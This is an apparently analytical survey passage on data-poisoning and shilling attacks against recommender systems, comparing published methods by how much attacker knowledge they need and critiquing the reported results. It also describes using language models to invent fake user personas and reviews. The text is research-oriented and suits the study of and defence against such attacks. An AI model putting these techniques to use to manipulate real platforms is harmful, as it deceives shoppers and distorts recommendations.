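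The adjusted cosine explains why the segment attack works on item-based systems. Every user $v$ who rated both items $i$ and $j$ adds this product to the top of the fraction:

$$(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)$$

Suppose a fake user gives a 5 to the target and to three horror films, and a 1 to 50 other films. The profile's average is 1.30, so both deviations are 3.70 and the product is 13.7. A genuine user who rates both films one star above their own average adds only 1. Here is the same calculation for three kinds of fake profile, each with 50 fillers:

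| Fake profile | Profile's average rating | Product for the target and one horror film |
|---|---|---|
| Segment attack, fillers rated 1 | 1.30 | 13.7 |
| Segment attack, fillers rated about 3.6 | 3.70 | 1.7 |
| Average attack, horror film with an average of 4.1 | 3.63 | 0.6 |

The low filler ratings pull down the profile's average, so the top ratings are further above it and the product is eight times as large. This fits Mobasher and colleagues' finding that the lowest possible rating gave the best results. The average attack also picks its fillers at random, so only about one fake profile in 34 includes any particular horror film, whereas every segment profile includes all three. Per account, the segment attack therefore adds around 700 times as much to the sum. The similarity rises by much less, because the formula divides by the size of the deviations and its result cannot exceed 1.

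The system ignores items with negative similarity, so the fillers drop out of the prediction, which then depends largely on the horror fans' own 4s and 5s for the favourites. Someone who dislikes those films, or has never rated them, gets no such boost.

Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on horror fans, whom they identified by high ratings for *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They chose the films from public lists of popular horror films and thrillers, so this step needed no data from the site. With a 1% share, or about nine accounts, the hit ratio among these fans was far above anything the average attack achieved. Its graph has a scale that runs to 60%, compared with 3% for the average and bandwagon attacks. A second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, confirmed the result. When the researchers relaxed the definition of a horror fan from three liked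 films to two and then one, the effect weakened each time, but it was still strong with two.

The attack raised the target much less among users in general, so it suits products with an obvious group of fans. A seller of phone chargers, for example, would struggle to find a group whose favourites are worth copying.

### Copying real users

The sampling attack copies complete profiles of genuine users and adds a top rating for the target. Mobasher and colleagues consider it the least practical attack because it requires so much data. However, its fake users are hard to detect. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, used complete rating data to create fake users in five ways, then tried to find them with two common statistics that measure how unusual a user's ratings are. On BookCrossing, a dataset of book ratings, this check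 caught every fake user from the random, average and bandwagon attacks but only 7% of the copies. The corresponding figures were 100% and 8% on the FilmTrust film ratings, and at least 98% and 10% on MovieLens-1M, which has a million film ratings.

### All the ratings, or 30% of them

An attacker with the rating table can also use it to choose fillers. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) attacks NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The attacker trains a similar model on the ratings, adds a fake user who likes the target, and uses the model to predict what else that user would rate. The attacker then takes the 30 items with the highest predictions as the fillers. A penalty on items that earlier fake users rated spreads the fillers over the catalogue.

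The version of NeuMF under attack records only whether somebody rated an item, not the score. Knowing the average ratings is therefore useless against it, and the random attack just picks items blindly. The only useful knowledge is which items the same people tend to rate. The hit ratios below are for top-ten lists on the 943-person film dataset, where unpopular targets are films with fewer than six ratings.

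| Fake-user share | Random attack, random targets | Planned attack, random targets | Random attack, unpopular targets | Planned attack, unpopular targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.34% | 0.46% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| 3% | 0.53% | 1.00% | 0.13% | 1.11% |
| 5% | 0.78% | 1.51% | 0.25% | 2.06% |

With a 5% share of fake accounts, planning roughly doubled the hit ratio for random targets and multiplied it by eight for unpopular ones. Returns did not diminish in this range, as five times as many accounts (5% instead of 1%) produced eleven times as many hits for unpopular targets. The numbers are all small, however. With 47 fake accounts, the planned attack put an unpopular film in front of about 19 people, and the random attack reached about two.

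Huang and colleagues then hid most of the data from the attacker. They used MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, and a 5% share of fake users. In one test the attacker knew 30% of the ratings, and in another it knew all the ratings of 30% of the users. The MF attack in the table is an older method designed to attack ordinary matrix factorisation.

| Attack | All ratings | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
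|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Random | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Bandwagon | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| MF attack | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| Planned attack | 0.99% | 0.92% | 0.91% |

With less than a third of the data, the planned attack kept about three-quarters of its lead over the random attack. The bandwagon attack did worse than the random attack, so for it, incomplete data was worse than none. This might be because Huang and colleagues judged popularity on rating data by a film's average score, which is unreliable when the attacker has only a few ratings per film.

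The target film reached about 10 users before the attack, 42 after the random attack, 56 when the attacker had 30% of the ratings and 60 when it had all of them. Access to all the ratings added about 18 users compared with the random attack, for an attacker running 302 accounts with 31 ratings each. The attacker also knew the recommender's structure, so the gain is not due to the ratings alone. The results are averages over 30 training runs, but they cover only five target films.

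### What a crawler can collect

Outsiders have to collect ratings from what the site displays, rather than receiving a random 30% of them. They usually use a crawler, a program that visits pages and follows their links. Aiolli and colleagues simulated crawling a site where an item's page lists the people who rated it and a person's page lists the items that person rated, so every visit reveals some ratings and new pages to visit. They compared rules for choosing the next page. Choosing at random found few ratings. Going to the page with the most known links, or with the most reviews if the site displays that number, worked much better. On the smaller datasets, these two rules usually uncovered more than 60% of the ratings from at most a tenth of the pages.

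For the attacks, the crawler stopped after 0.5% of the user and item pages, about 18 pages on FilmTrust, 49 on MovieLens-1M and 98 on BookCrossing. The attacker used this data to build fake users, adding 5% as many as there were genuine users, to push one fairly popular item. The recommender was a standard nearest-neighbour system with 40 neighbours.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Share of possible ratings present | Attacks from crawled data |
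|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 1.13% | Worked, except with random crawling |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 0.28% | Failed |
| Goodreads | 18,891 | 25,475 | 0.29% | Failed |
| MovieLens-20M | 138,493 | 26,164 | 0.55% | Failed |
| Netflix | 480,188 | 17,770 | 1.18% | Failed |

On MovieLens-1M, too, attackers generally did better with the full ratings than with crawled ones. The target's predicted ratings rose by about one star in all the attacks that Aiolli and colleagues report, but this was seldom enough to get it into the top ten. They conclude that an attacker can learn a lot from crawling and still fail to shill a large site.

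Having too few fake ratings can't fully explain why the attack failed on BookCrossing. The researchers also set the profile size to 5%. If that means 5% of the catalogue, each of the 95 fake users rated about 880 books, and together they would have added about 84,000 ratings to the 93,000 genuine ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

Aiolli and colleagues attribute the success on FilmTrust to its small size and relatively dense ratings. Density alone can't be the reason, since the Netflix data is just as dense and the attack failed there. Catalogue size is a better explanation, because FilmTrust has by far the fewest items in the table, which leaves the target fewer items to outrank. But with so few datasets, the number of users or the way ratings cluster on popular items could explain the results equally well.

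The studies also judge success differently. Aiolli and colleagues plot hit ratios on a scale up to 100%, where Huang and colleagues' best result on MovieLens-1M, a rise from 0.17% to 0.99%, would look like a failure. Huang and colleagues call their attack effective because it raised the hit ratio almost sixfold. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. A seller would side with Aiolli and colleagues, since 50 extra viewers are a small gain for 302 accounts.

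Other differences between the experiments are harder to separate. Aiolli and colleagues used standard attacks, while Huang and colleagues used a model to plan theirs. One recommender was neighbour-based and the other was a neural network. The data differed too, because a crawler that follows the busiest pages collects mostly ratings of popular items, whereas Huang and colleagues' partial data covered all users or complete profiles. A fair test would run the planned attack on crawled data from each of these datasets.

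### Ratings from another site

An attacker could learn from the many sets of ratings that researchers have published, instead of from the site under attack. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with PC-Attack, training a neural network on 119,237 interactions from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. The network learns typical patterns in who interacts with what, without using the identity of any user or item, so the two sites don't need to share users or items.

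The attacker still needs up to 10% of the data from the site under attack. They start from a popular item and collect data on who bought it and what else those buyers bought. They also need to know who has interacted with the target item and roughly how many users and items the site has. The network uses this data to estimate which items would share users with the target after a successful attack, and the fake users interact with those items.

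Zeng and colleagues injected 50 fake users into each of three datasets, a share of 1.7% to 6.4%, and measured how often the target made a top-50 list. They tested seven recommenders on each dataset, for 21 cases in all, and compared PC-Attack with seven rivals that had all the data. PC-Attack beat every rival in 8 cases but lost to the random attack, which needs almost no data, in another 8. The outcome depended heavily on the recommender. On Amazon's tools and home improvement data, PC-Attack reached 20.6% of users with LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items, while the random attack reached 2.7%. With another neural recommender on the same data, PC-Attack reached 19.9% and the random attack 88.3%.

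Zeng and colleagues also gave PC-Attack all of the target site's data. In 10 of the 21 cases, it did worse than with 10% of the data. With LightGCN on the tools data, the hit ratio was 4.6% with all the data and 20.6% with 10% of it. As with Lam and Riedl's bots on the item-based system, giving the same method more of a resource sometimes made it less effective.

Zeng and colleagues don't report hit ratios before the attack, so it isn't clear how much of the 97% hit ratio that nearly every method reached with one recommender on FilmTrust was due to the attacks. Their results for the segment attack and for AUSH, the method of Lin and colleagues, are also identical to four decimal places in all 21 cases. This looks like a copying error, so the results for at least one of the two are unreliable.

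### A language model's general knowledge

A large language model is trained on a lot of text about books, films and products, so some attackers could use one in place of data from the site. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, the model writes reviews to go with the fake ratings. The method, RAGAN, still needs some of the site's ratings and the items' public pictures, descriptions and titles. It learns from genuine profiles how to choose ratings, and a surrogate model that takes in both ratings and reviews helps improve them. The table shows top-ten hit ratios on Amazon's musical instruments data with a fake-user share of 3%. R-Trojan, the strongest competing method, also writes reviews, but with an older language model.

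| Recommender | Random attack | R-Trojan, all data | RAGAN, all data | RAGAN, half the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (matrix factorisation) | 26.5% | 55.3% | 63.1% | 57.8% |
| NCF (neural network) | 15.0% | 33.8% | 42.1% | 39.0% |
| LightGCN | 6.0% | 18.6% | 25.7% | 22.0% |

With half the data, RAGAN lost between 7% and 14% of its hit ratio here, and between 4% and 11% on Yelp. It still beat every rival that had all the data. As with Huang and colleagues' attack, the second half of the ratings adds little to the first. However, the paper has no results for less than 50% of the data, and a crawler would collect far less than that from a large site.

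None of the three recommenders in the table uses reviews, so the text can only have helped indirectly, by giving the surrogate model used to plan the ratings more to learn from. When the language model had no example reviews to imitate, its text was less useful, and the hit ratio on WRMF fell from 63.1% to 55.8%, about the same as R-Trojan's.

Gu and colleagues' own method, Agent4SR, does not use the rating table. It gives a language model (GPT-4o-mini) the target's title and category and has it describe the sort of person who would like the target. This description becomes the personality of a fake user, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. A second query checks that this person would want the target, and a further step picks a varied set of personalities. Each fake user then looks at the items the site shows, chooses some that suit its personality, and rates and reviews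 them. The reviews mention features that the filler items share with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text will associate them.

Here are the top-ten hit ratios on Gu and colleagues' two rating-based models, for ten randomly chosen targets and a fake-user share of 5%:

| Model and data | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment | Agent4SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, books | 10.0% | 6.9% | 7.3% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
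| NMF, car products | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| NMF, pet supplies | 7.0% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Neural, books | 4.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Neural, car products | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Neural, pet supplies | 15.0% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 18.9% |

Agent4SR beat the random attack every time. It also beat the average and bandwagon attacks, which use statistics that it lacks. The segment attack in this comparison is a weak stand-in for the original, because Gu and colleagues had no data on groups of users and used bestsellers as the group's favourites. An attacker who knew a real group's tastes might have done better.

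On two recommenders that also read reviews, no attack reached more than 2.7% of users. Agent4SR had the highest hit ratio in five of six combinations, often by a very small margin. Its clearest lead was on books, where it reached 1.12% of users, compared with 0.74% for the best rival attack, or about 39 people instead of 25. The figure dropped to 0.78% when the fake users had random personalities instead of ones inferred from the target book, so most of the lead on this dataset depended on the language model's guess about who would like the book.

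Agent4SR gets some site data, since its fake users choose from the items the site shows them. Gu and colleagues could not run a live site, so they simulated these displays by showing popular items more often. The fake users' choices therefore reflected how popular items were in the dataset, even though the attacker never saw the popularity figures. Real account holders would get similar hints from a shop's home page, but how useful those hints are depends on how the shop chooses what to display.

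## What does knowledge of the model add?

An attacker who has all the ratings but doesn't know the model still has to guess how the site uses them. The same fake profiles can work on one recommender and fail on another, as they did in Zeng and colleagues' tests. An attacker who knows which model the site runs can train a copy of it, try out fake profiles and keep the ones that work. Otherwise, the attacker has to test them on a surrogate model, and the attack may not work on the real one.

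### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Planning an attack in this way has two levels. The attacker chooses the fake profiles, and the site then trains its model on the genuine and fake data together. Only the target's exposure after that training counts, so every new set of profiles requires a new round of training. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the problem is

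$$\min_{R^f}\ \mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*;R^r)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{rec}(\theta;R^r,R^f)$$

Here $R^r$ and $R^f$ are the genuine and fake interactions, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal L_{rec}$ is the error that training reduces. The attack loss $\mathcal L_{atk}$ is low when the target scores well against the other items for many genuine users. The budget allows at most $\delta|U|$ fake users, where $|U|$ is the number of genuine users and $\delta$ is the fake-user share, and at most $N$ items per fake user, the profile size. Attackers use a loss instead of the hit ratio because a slightly better profile usually changes nobody's top ten, so the hit ratio stays the same and they can't use it to tell which small changes help.

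Attackers cannot try every possible set of fake profiles. The MovieLens-1M data in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* has 6,014 users and 3,232 films, and the standard budget is 60 fake users with 38 films each. That makes 2,280 choices among 3,232 films, or roughly $10^{8000}$ combinations. Attackers instead start with arbitrary profiles and calculate a gradient, which measures how the attack loss would respond to a small change in each entry. They adjust the entries accordingly and repeat.

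Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, show why this gradient is expensive. It has two parts:

$$\nabla_{R^f}\mathcal L_{atk}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{atk}}{\partial R^f}+\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{atk}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial R^f}$$

The left-hand term covers any direct effect of the fake data on the predictions. In matrix factorisation trained by small steps it is zero, because the predictions depend only on the factors. The right-hand term covers the effect of the fake data on the trained parameters, through which the attack works. The fake data influences every training step, so an exact calculation has to go back through all the steps that led to $\theta^*$. With $m$ parameters and $L$ steps, each revision of the profiles takes extra time and memory proportional to $Lm$.

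Retracing 100 steps of a model with 128 factors for each of 27,000 users and items requires storing about 350 million numbers, which a modern graphics card can hold. For a shop with 100 million users and items, the total would be almost 4,000 times as large.

Tang and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. The attacker can retrace only the last few training steps, or can choose a surrogate whose predictions depend directly on the data, which makes the left-hand term nonzero, and then ignore the right-hand term. According to Tang and colleagues, the four earlier optimised attacks they reviewed all left out the right-hand term, which made them weaker than they could have been. One of these attacks, from *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), also reduces the problem by identifying the genuine users who most influence the target's recommendations.

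To measure how much an exact gradient helps, Tang and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 900 genuine users and 300 items, added 100 fake users and attacked a matrix factorisation model called WRMF, with full knowledge of it. Retracing all 100 steps gave an HR@10 of 0.568. Retracing only the last five gave 0.368, about two-thirds of that, for a twentieth of the extra work. When they used an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it) as the surrogate, retracing some steps worked better than retracing none, but retracing all of them was not best. They suspect that a little error in the gradient helps the search escape poor solutions.

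### Attackers who know the algorithm and its parameters

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, assume that the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. They do this to test the worst case, but they also think an attacker could learn the algorithm fairly easily, for instance from an insider.

Their method avoids retracing the training by using a property of its result. Once matrix factorisation has reduced its error as far as it can, each item's factors satisfy an equation that involves the factors of everyone who rated the item. From it, Li and colleagues derive how far the factors $v_j$ of item $j$ move when fake user $i$ changes their rating $\tilde M_{ij}$:

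$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde M_{ij}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u} u\,u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\tilde u_i$$

The sum runs over the factors $u$ of everyone who rated the item, including fake users, and $\tilde u_i$ denotes the fake user's factors. As in Shams and Leith's formula, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and each additional rater reduces the effect of a fake rating. Li and colleagues hold the genuine users' factors fixed here, although retraining would change them too.

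In the simpler version of the method, the attacker picks each fake user's items at random and optimises only the ratings. In the other version, the attacker also keeps the ratings close to each film's genuine average and spread. Li and colleagues tested both on 20 million film ratings, with a target film whose predicted rating was slightly above average. Both raised the target's rating more than fake users with random items and ratings did. The simpler version worked somewhat better, but a statistical test could distinguish its choice of films from that of genuine users ($p<0.05$). The test did not distinguish the other version's choice from that of genuine users ($p$ about 0.7).

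In this comparison, the random fake users were created without knowledge of the model or the ratings, while the optimising attacker knew both, so the gain could come from either.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, compared different levels of model knowledge. Their recommender treats users and items as points in a network, with a link wherever somebody rated something. To make recommendations for Alice, it simulates a walker who starts from her and follows links at random, preferring high ratings. At each step, the walker jumps back to Alice with probability $\alpha$, called the restart probability. The share of time spent at each point, $p_u$ for user $u$, satisfies

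$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving along each link and $e_u$ is 1 for the user and 0 everywhere else. The system recommends the unrated items where the walker spends the most time. A fake user who rates both the target and a film that Alice likes opens a new route: from Alice to the film, to the fake user, to the target. If 100 genuine users gave the film similar ratings, the walker turns towards the fake user only about once in 100 visits. A popular film is on more people's routes but sends fewer walkers to the target each time, and the attacker has to balance the two.

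Fang and colleagues relax the two-level problem by treating ratings as continuous numbers, using the walker's probabilities in place of the hit ratio, and rounding the ratings at the end. An attacker who knew the algorithm and restart probability, with a 1% share of fake users, could raise an unpopular item's top-ten hit ratio about 580-fold, though from a tiny starting point. In one comparison, an unpopular item was recommended to 0.4% of users under this attack and 0.0% under an attack designed for another type of recommender.

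Attackers who knew the algorithm but not the restart probability could still raise hit ratios substantially, perhaps because of the network's structure. Any item that a user hasn't rated is at least three steps away (item, user, item), so a high restart probability penalises the target item and its closest competitors equally. It changes only the balance between three-step routes and longer ones. Other algorithms may have settings that matter more to an attacker.

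### Attackers who know nothing about the model

An attacker who doesn't know the type of algorithm may choose the wrong kind of surrogate. Fang and colleagues found that fake users planned using their network model also worked on matrix factorisation. Tang and colleagues ran a larger test on Gowalla, a record of which places people visited, with 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They used WRMF to plan attacks with 131 fake users, a 1% share, then trained six models on the poisoned data. A hit means that at least one of five target places appeared in a user's top 50. Popular places are the top 5% by number of visits, and unpopular ones are the bottom half.

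| Site's model | Popular targets, before | Popular targets, after | Unpopular targets, before | Unpopular targets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as surrogate) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NCF (neural network) | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE (user autoencoder) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| CML (distance-based) | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
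| Item-based neighbours | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

The attack was planned for WRMF but worked on every model. For popular targets, it gained 4 percentage points on WRMF and more than 10 on the item-based system, so some recommenders are easier to attack than others. For unpopular targets, the gain was largest on WRMF, but only slightly larger than on NCF or CML.

Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote. This doesn't contradict the dilution formula, which describes scores rather than positions on recommendation lists. The share of WRMF's users who were recommended an unpopular place rose 37-fold, from 0.05% to 1.83%, but that is a gain of about 230 people, while the popular places gained more than 500.

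Other surrogates gave less reliable results. An attack planned on WRMF that left out the right-hand term of the gradient did much worse on most models than one that retraced 10% of the training steps. But with the autoencoder as surrogate, retracing 10% of the steps usually transferred no better than retracing none. A more exact solution is a better attack on the surrogate, but that advantage may not carry over to a different model.

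### Planning for a model that might be different

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* treats this loss as overfitting. The attacker tunes the profiles so closely to one surrogate that some of what they exploit doesn't exist in other models. Its method, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

$$\min_{R^f}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*+\Delta;R^r)$$

The attacker trains the surrogate as before, then shifts its parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, in the direction that weakens the attack most. This produces a nearby model on which the current profiles work badly. The attacker improves the profiles against that model, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Each revision requires only one more gradient calculation, which takes far less compute than training.

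A mathematical argument backs this up. If the parameters $\theta^v$ of the site's model lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, then

$$\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^v)\le\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{atk}(\theta^*)\rVert+\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\epsilon^2$$

where $c$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. An ordinary attack reduces only the first term on the right, whereas SharpAP also reduces the second, the steepness of the loss around the surrogate. The weak point is the condition. Rotating all the user and item factors of a matrix factorisation model together leaves every prediction unchanged but can move the parameters a long way. Two copies of the same model can therefore be far apart by this measure, let alone two different models. The case for the method has to rest on its results.

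These are top-20 hit ratios on MovieLens-1M with WRMF as the surrogate, five random target films and 60 fake users. RevAdv is Tang and colleagues' method. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank pairs of items correctly, and SGL and SimGCL add training signals to LightGCN.

| Site's model | No attack | Random attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 6.20% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
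| BPR | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.75% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 1.59% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

SharpAP improved on RevAdv by 5% when the site used the same model as the surrogate and by 15% to 31% when it used a different one, as one would expect if SharpAP reduces overfitting to the surrogate. The paper's text gives larger improvements, 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but these figures match its improvements over no attack, not over RevAdv. SharpAP also improved four other gradient-based methods on all five models.

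The gains are modest when counted in users. On BPR, the target films reached about 177 users before the attack, 200 with RevAdv and 261 with SharpAP. The random attack had practically no effect at this budget, so the gains came from planning. With WRMF on a much larger dataset of Amazon books (52,643 users and 91,599 items), an attacker with 526 fake users and about 30,000 fake interactions raised the number of users who saw a target from 85 to 102.

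*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also tested attacks meant to promote target films to the 1,705 women in the film data but not to the 4,309 men. The measure was the hit ratio among women minus that among men. For popular films on BPR, the top-ten difference was 1.1 points without an attack, 1.5 with RevAdv and 3.6 with SharpAP.

In an additional experiment, the paper varied the share of fake users from 1% to 9%, with LightGCN as the site's model. The attack's effect grew with the share on both the film and Gowalla data. It grew faster on the film data, which has less than a quarter as many items competing for the ten recommended places. SharpAP outperformed the methods it was compared with at every share.

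Fake users interacted with between half and four times as many items as an average genuine user, or 19 to 152 films in MovieLens-1M. The effect, however, rose with profile size only up to a point and then fell. The paper's explanation is that too many items add noise. The algorithm itself probably contributes, because it gives each fake user exactly the $N$ items with the highest scores, although the budget allows fewer. Once the useful items run out, it fills the remaining places with less useful ones. An attacker who left those places empty would lose nothing from a larger budget.

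SharpAP also depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. A very small value turns it back into the ordinary attack, and a large one tailors the attack to models that recommend too badly for any site to run. The researchers found the best value, 0.05, in experiments where they could see the results on the site's model, whereas a real attacker would have to guess it.

### Attackers who can see the recommendations

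Anyone with an account can see what a site recommends. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses these recommendations as its only source of information, without the ratings or the algorithm. Some sites show similar items on each product's page, and the attacker can record them by moving from page to page. Others base recommendations on a user's history, so the attacker has to open accounts, rate a few random items and record what the site recommends.

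The surrogate represents each item by 128 numbers. Training places items that the site recommends together close to each other, with higher-ranked ones closer than lower-ranked ones. The attacker then works out how the items would have to move for the target to be near many others, and uses these movements to decide which pairs of items fake users should choose together.

Zhang and colleagues collected 100,000 lists of 20 recommendations for each of nine datasets and each of nine recommenders. Their surrogate reproduced at least 70% of the original recommendations every time. It matched an average of 92% of the top ten on the smallest film dataset. The average fell to 77% on a network of four million scientific articles because the sample covered only a small part of it. On live sites, the surrogate matched 97% of the top-ten lists for rental homes in Manhattan, where the sample covered a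 quarter of the listings, and 50% of the top-20 lists for Amazon as a whole, where the sample covered 0.014%.

The researchers took the test items from the samples they had collected, so these figures partly measure how well the surrogate memorised lists it was trained on. A stricter test compared the similarity of each pair of items in the surrogate with their similarity in the original. The correlation was moderate, between 0.48 and 0.68 on five recommenders.

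Collecting the samples can take many fake accounts or a lot of time. By the paper's definition, when recommendations depend on a user's history, each list comes from a separate fake account. For a film dataset with 943 genuine users, the attacker would need 100,000 accounts to prepare an attack that uses 47, and the reported attack sizes count only the 47. Reusing accounts or collecting fewer lists would reduce this number. In a separate test with 1,000 to 15,000 lists, the surrogate's accuracy rose with more lists and then levelled off, though more slowly for the largest catalogues. Where product pages show similar items, the attacker needs no accounts for sampling, but collecting 100,000 pages would take 17 days at the four requests a minute that Zhang and colleagues allowed themselves.

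In *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (2020), the attacker knows part of the data but not the algorithm, and uses some of the fake users to observe the system. These users first behave normally and record their recommendations, to find out which items the system tends to recommend. The rest then use those items in the attack. An attacker with 100 accounts who uses 20 to observe has 80 left, so the knowledge must make each of the 80 at least a quarter more effective to make up for the lost accounts.

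Against the neural recommender NCF on MovieLens-1M, the outputs-only attack took 0.9% of top-ten places with a fake-user share of 0.1%, 1.2% with 1%, 7.5% with 3% and 30% with 5%. The effect was small up to 1% and then rose steeply, whereas attacks on the older user-based systems had diminishing returns.

### Recommenders that send out their parameters

Some recommenders reveal part of the model by design. In a federated recommender, each person's ratings stay on their own device. A central server sends every participant the current item factors, also called item embeddings. Each device uses its ratings to calculate improvements to these factors and sends the improvements back to the server, which combines those from many devices. A fake participant therefore receives the item factors too, without needing a surrogate. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and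 colleagues, 2024) studies attacks by such participants.

*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) explains why obscure items are also easier to attack in federated recommendation. Participants only send meaningful updates for items they have interacted with, so the server receives many updates for a bestseller and few for an obscure item. Genuine updates dilute false ones, much as genuine ratings dilute fake ones on an ordinary site.

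However, attackers on federated systems gain more control over training as well as knowledge of the model. On an ordinary site, a fake user can only submit ratings within the scale, and the site does the training. A fake participant in a federated system does its own calculations and can send back any numbers that the server accepts. The success of such an attack therefore doesn't show how much seeing the model's parameters helped.

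### How much each level is worth

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* repeats the MovieLens-1M experiment with LightGCN instead of WRMF as the surrogate, so the gain from knowing the type of model can be measured. The table gives the rise in the top-20 hit ratio compared with no attack, averaged over the paper's five gradient-based methods, first without SharpAP and then with it.

| Site's model | Surrogate | Five methods alone | With SharpAP |
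|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | LightGCN | 1.08 points | 1.87 points |
| LightGCN | WRMF | 0.89 points | 2.19 points |
| WRMF | WRMF | 1.41 points | 1.80 points |
| WRMF | LightGCN | 1.11 points | 1.61 points |

For the ordinary methods, using a surrogate of the same type as the site's model increased the gain by about a quarter, or 12 extra users on LightGCN and 18 on WRMF, out of 6,014. At this budget, adding SharpAP to the wrong surrogate increased the gain more than switching to the right one, whichever model the site ran. With SharpAP, WRMF was the better surrogate even when the site ran LightGCN, perhaps because a simpler model has fewer peculiarities for the attacker to overfit.

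Zhang and colleagues compare an attacker who sees only recommendations with one who knows everything. The second attacker's white-box attacks are the two versions of Li and colleagues' method, and the table uses whichever did better. The figures are the share of top-ten places that the target items took, not the share of users who saw a target item.

| Data and site's model | Bandwagon, 1% | Outputs only, 1% | White-box, 1% | Bandwagon, 5% | Outputs only, 5% | White-box, 5% |
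|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, ALS | 1.5% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 12.4% | 25.4% | 31.2% |
| Films, SVD | 1.4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| Films, BPR | 1.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| Amazon music, ALS | 1.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 35.9% | 47.8% |
| Amazon music, SVD | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 19.9% | 43.3% | 49.6% |
| Amazon music, BPR | 1.3% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 20.3% | 44.6% | 47.3% |

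All three models are forms of matrix factorisation. *Reverse Attack* claims in its introduction that its method outperforms white-box rivals, but at least one of the two white-box attacks did better in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, data and attack size. The outputs-only attack reached 46% to 85% of the white-box result when the share of fake users was 1%, and 75% to 94% when it was 5%. Full knowledge therefore helps attackers most when they have few accounts.

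By linear interpolation between the tested sizes in these results, an outputs-only attacker would need 1.2 to 2 times as many fake users to match a white-box attacker with a 1% share. The real figure is probably somewhat higher because the curve bends upwards, but it is below 3 because a 3% share was more than enough in all six cases. Knowing the item averages gave a similar advantage in Lam and Riedl's user-based system.

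Even that overstates the value of knowing the model alone, because the white-box attackers also had all the ratings. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker with the right model but only 30% of the ratings would keep much of the advantage. The comparison also leaves out the accounts used for sampling, which could cost far more than the extra fake users on a site with history-based recommendations.

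## Can better planning make up for few fake accounts?

On a platform with a million users, a 1% share of fake users is 10,000 accounts. Each has to get through registration and then look enough like a real customer's account to stay open. According to *IndirectAD*, this burden leads many people to doubt that shilling is a realistic threat to large platforms. The paper's own attack aims for a share of 0.05%, or 500 accounts on a platform of that size. Other researchers have tried to use fewer accounts by choosing more carefully whom to target or what each fake user does.

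### Is there a 1% threshold?

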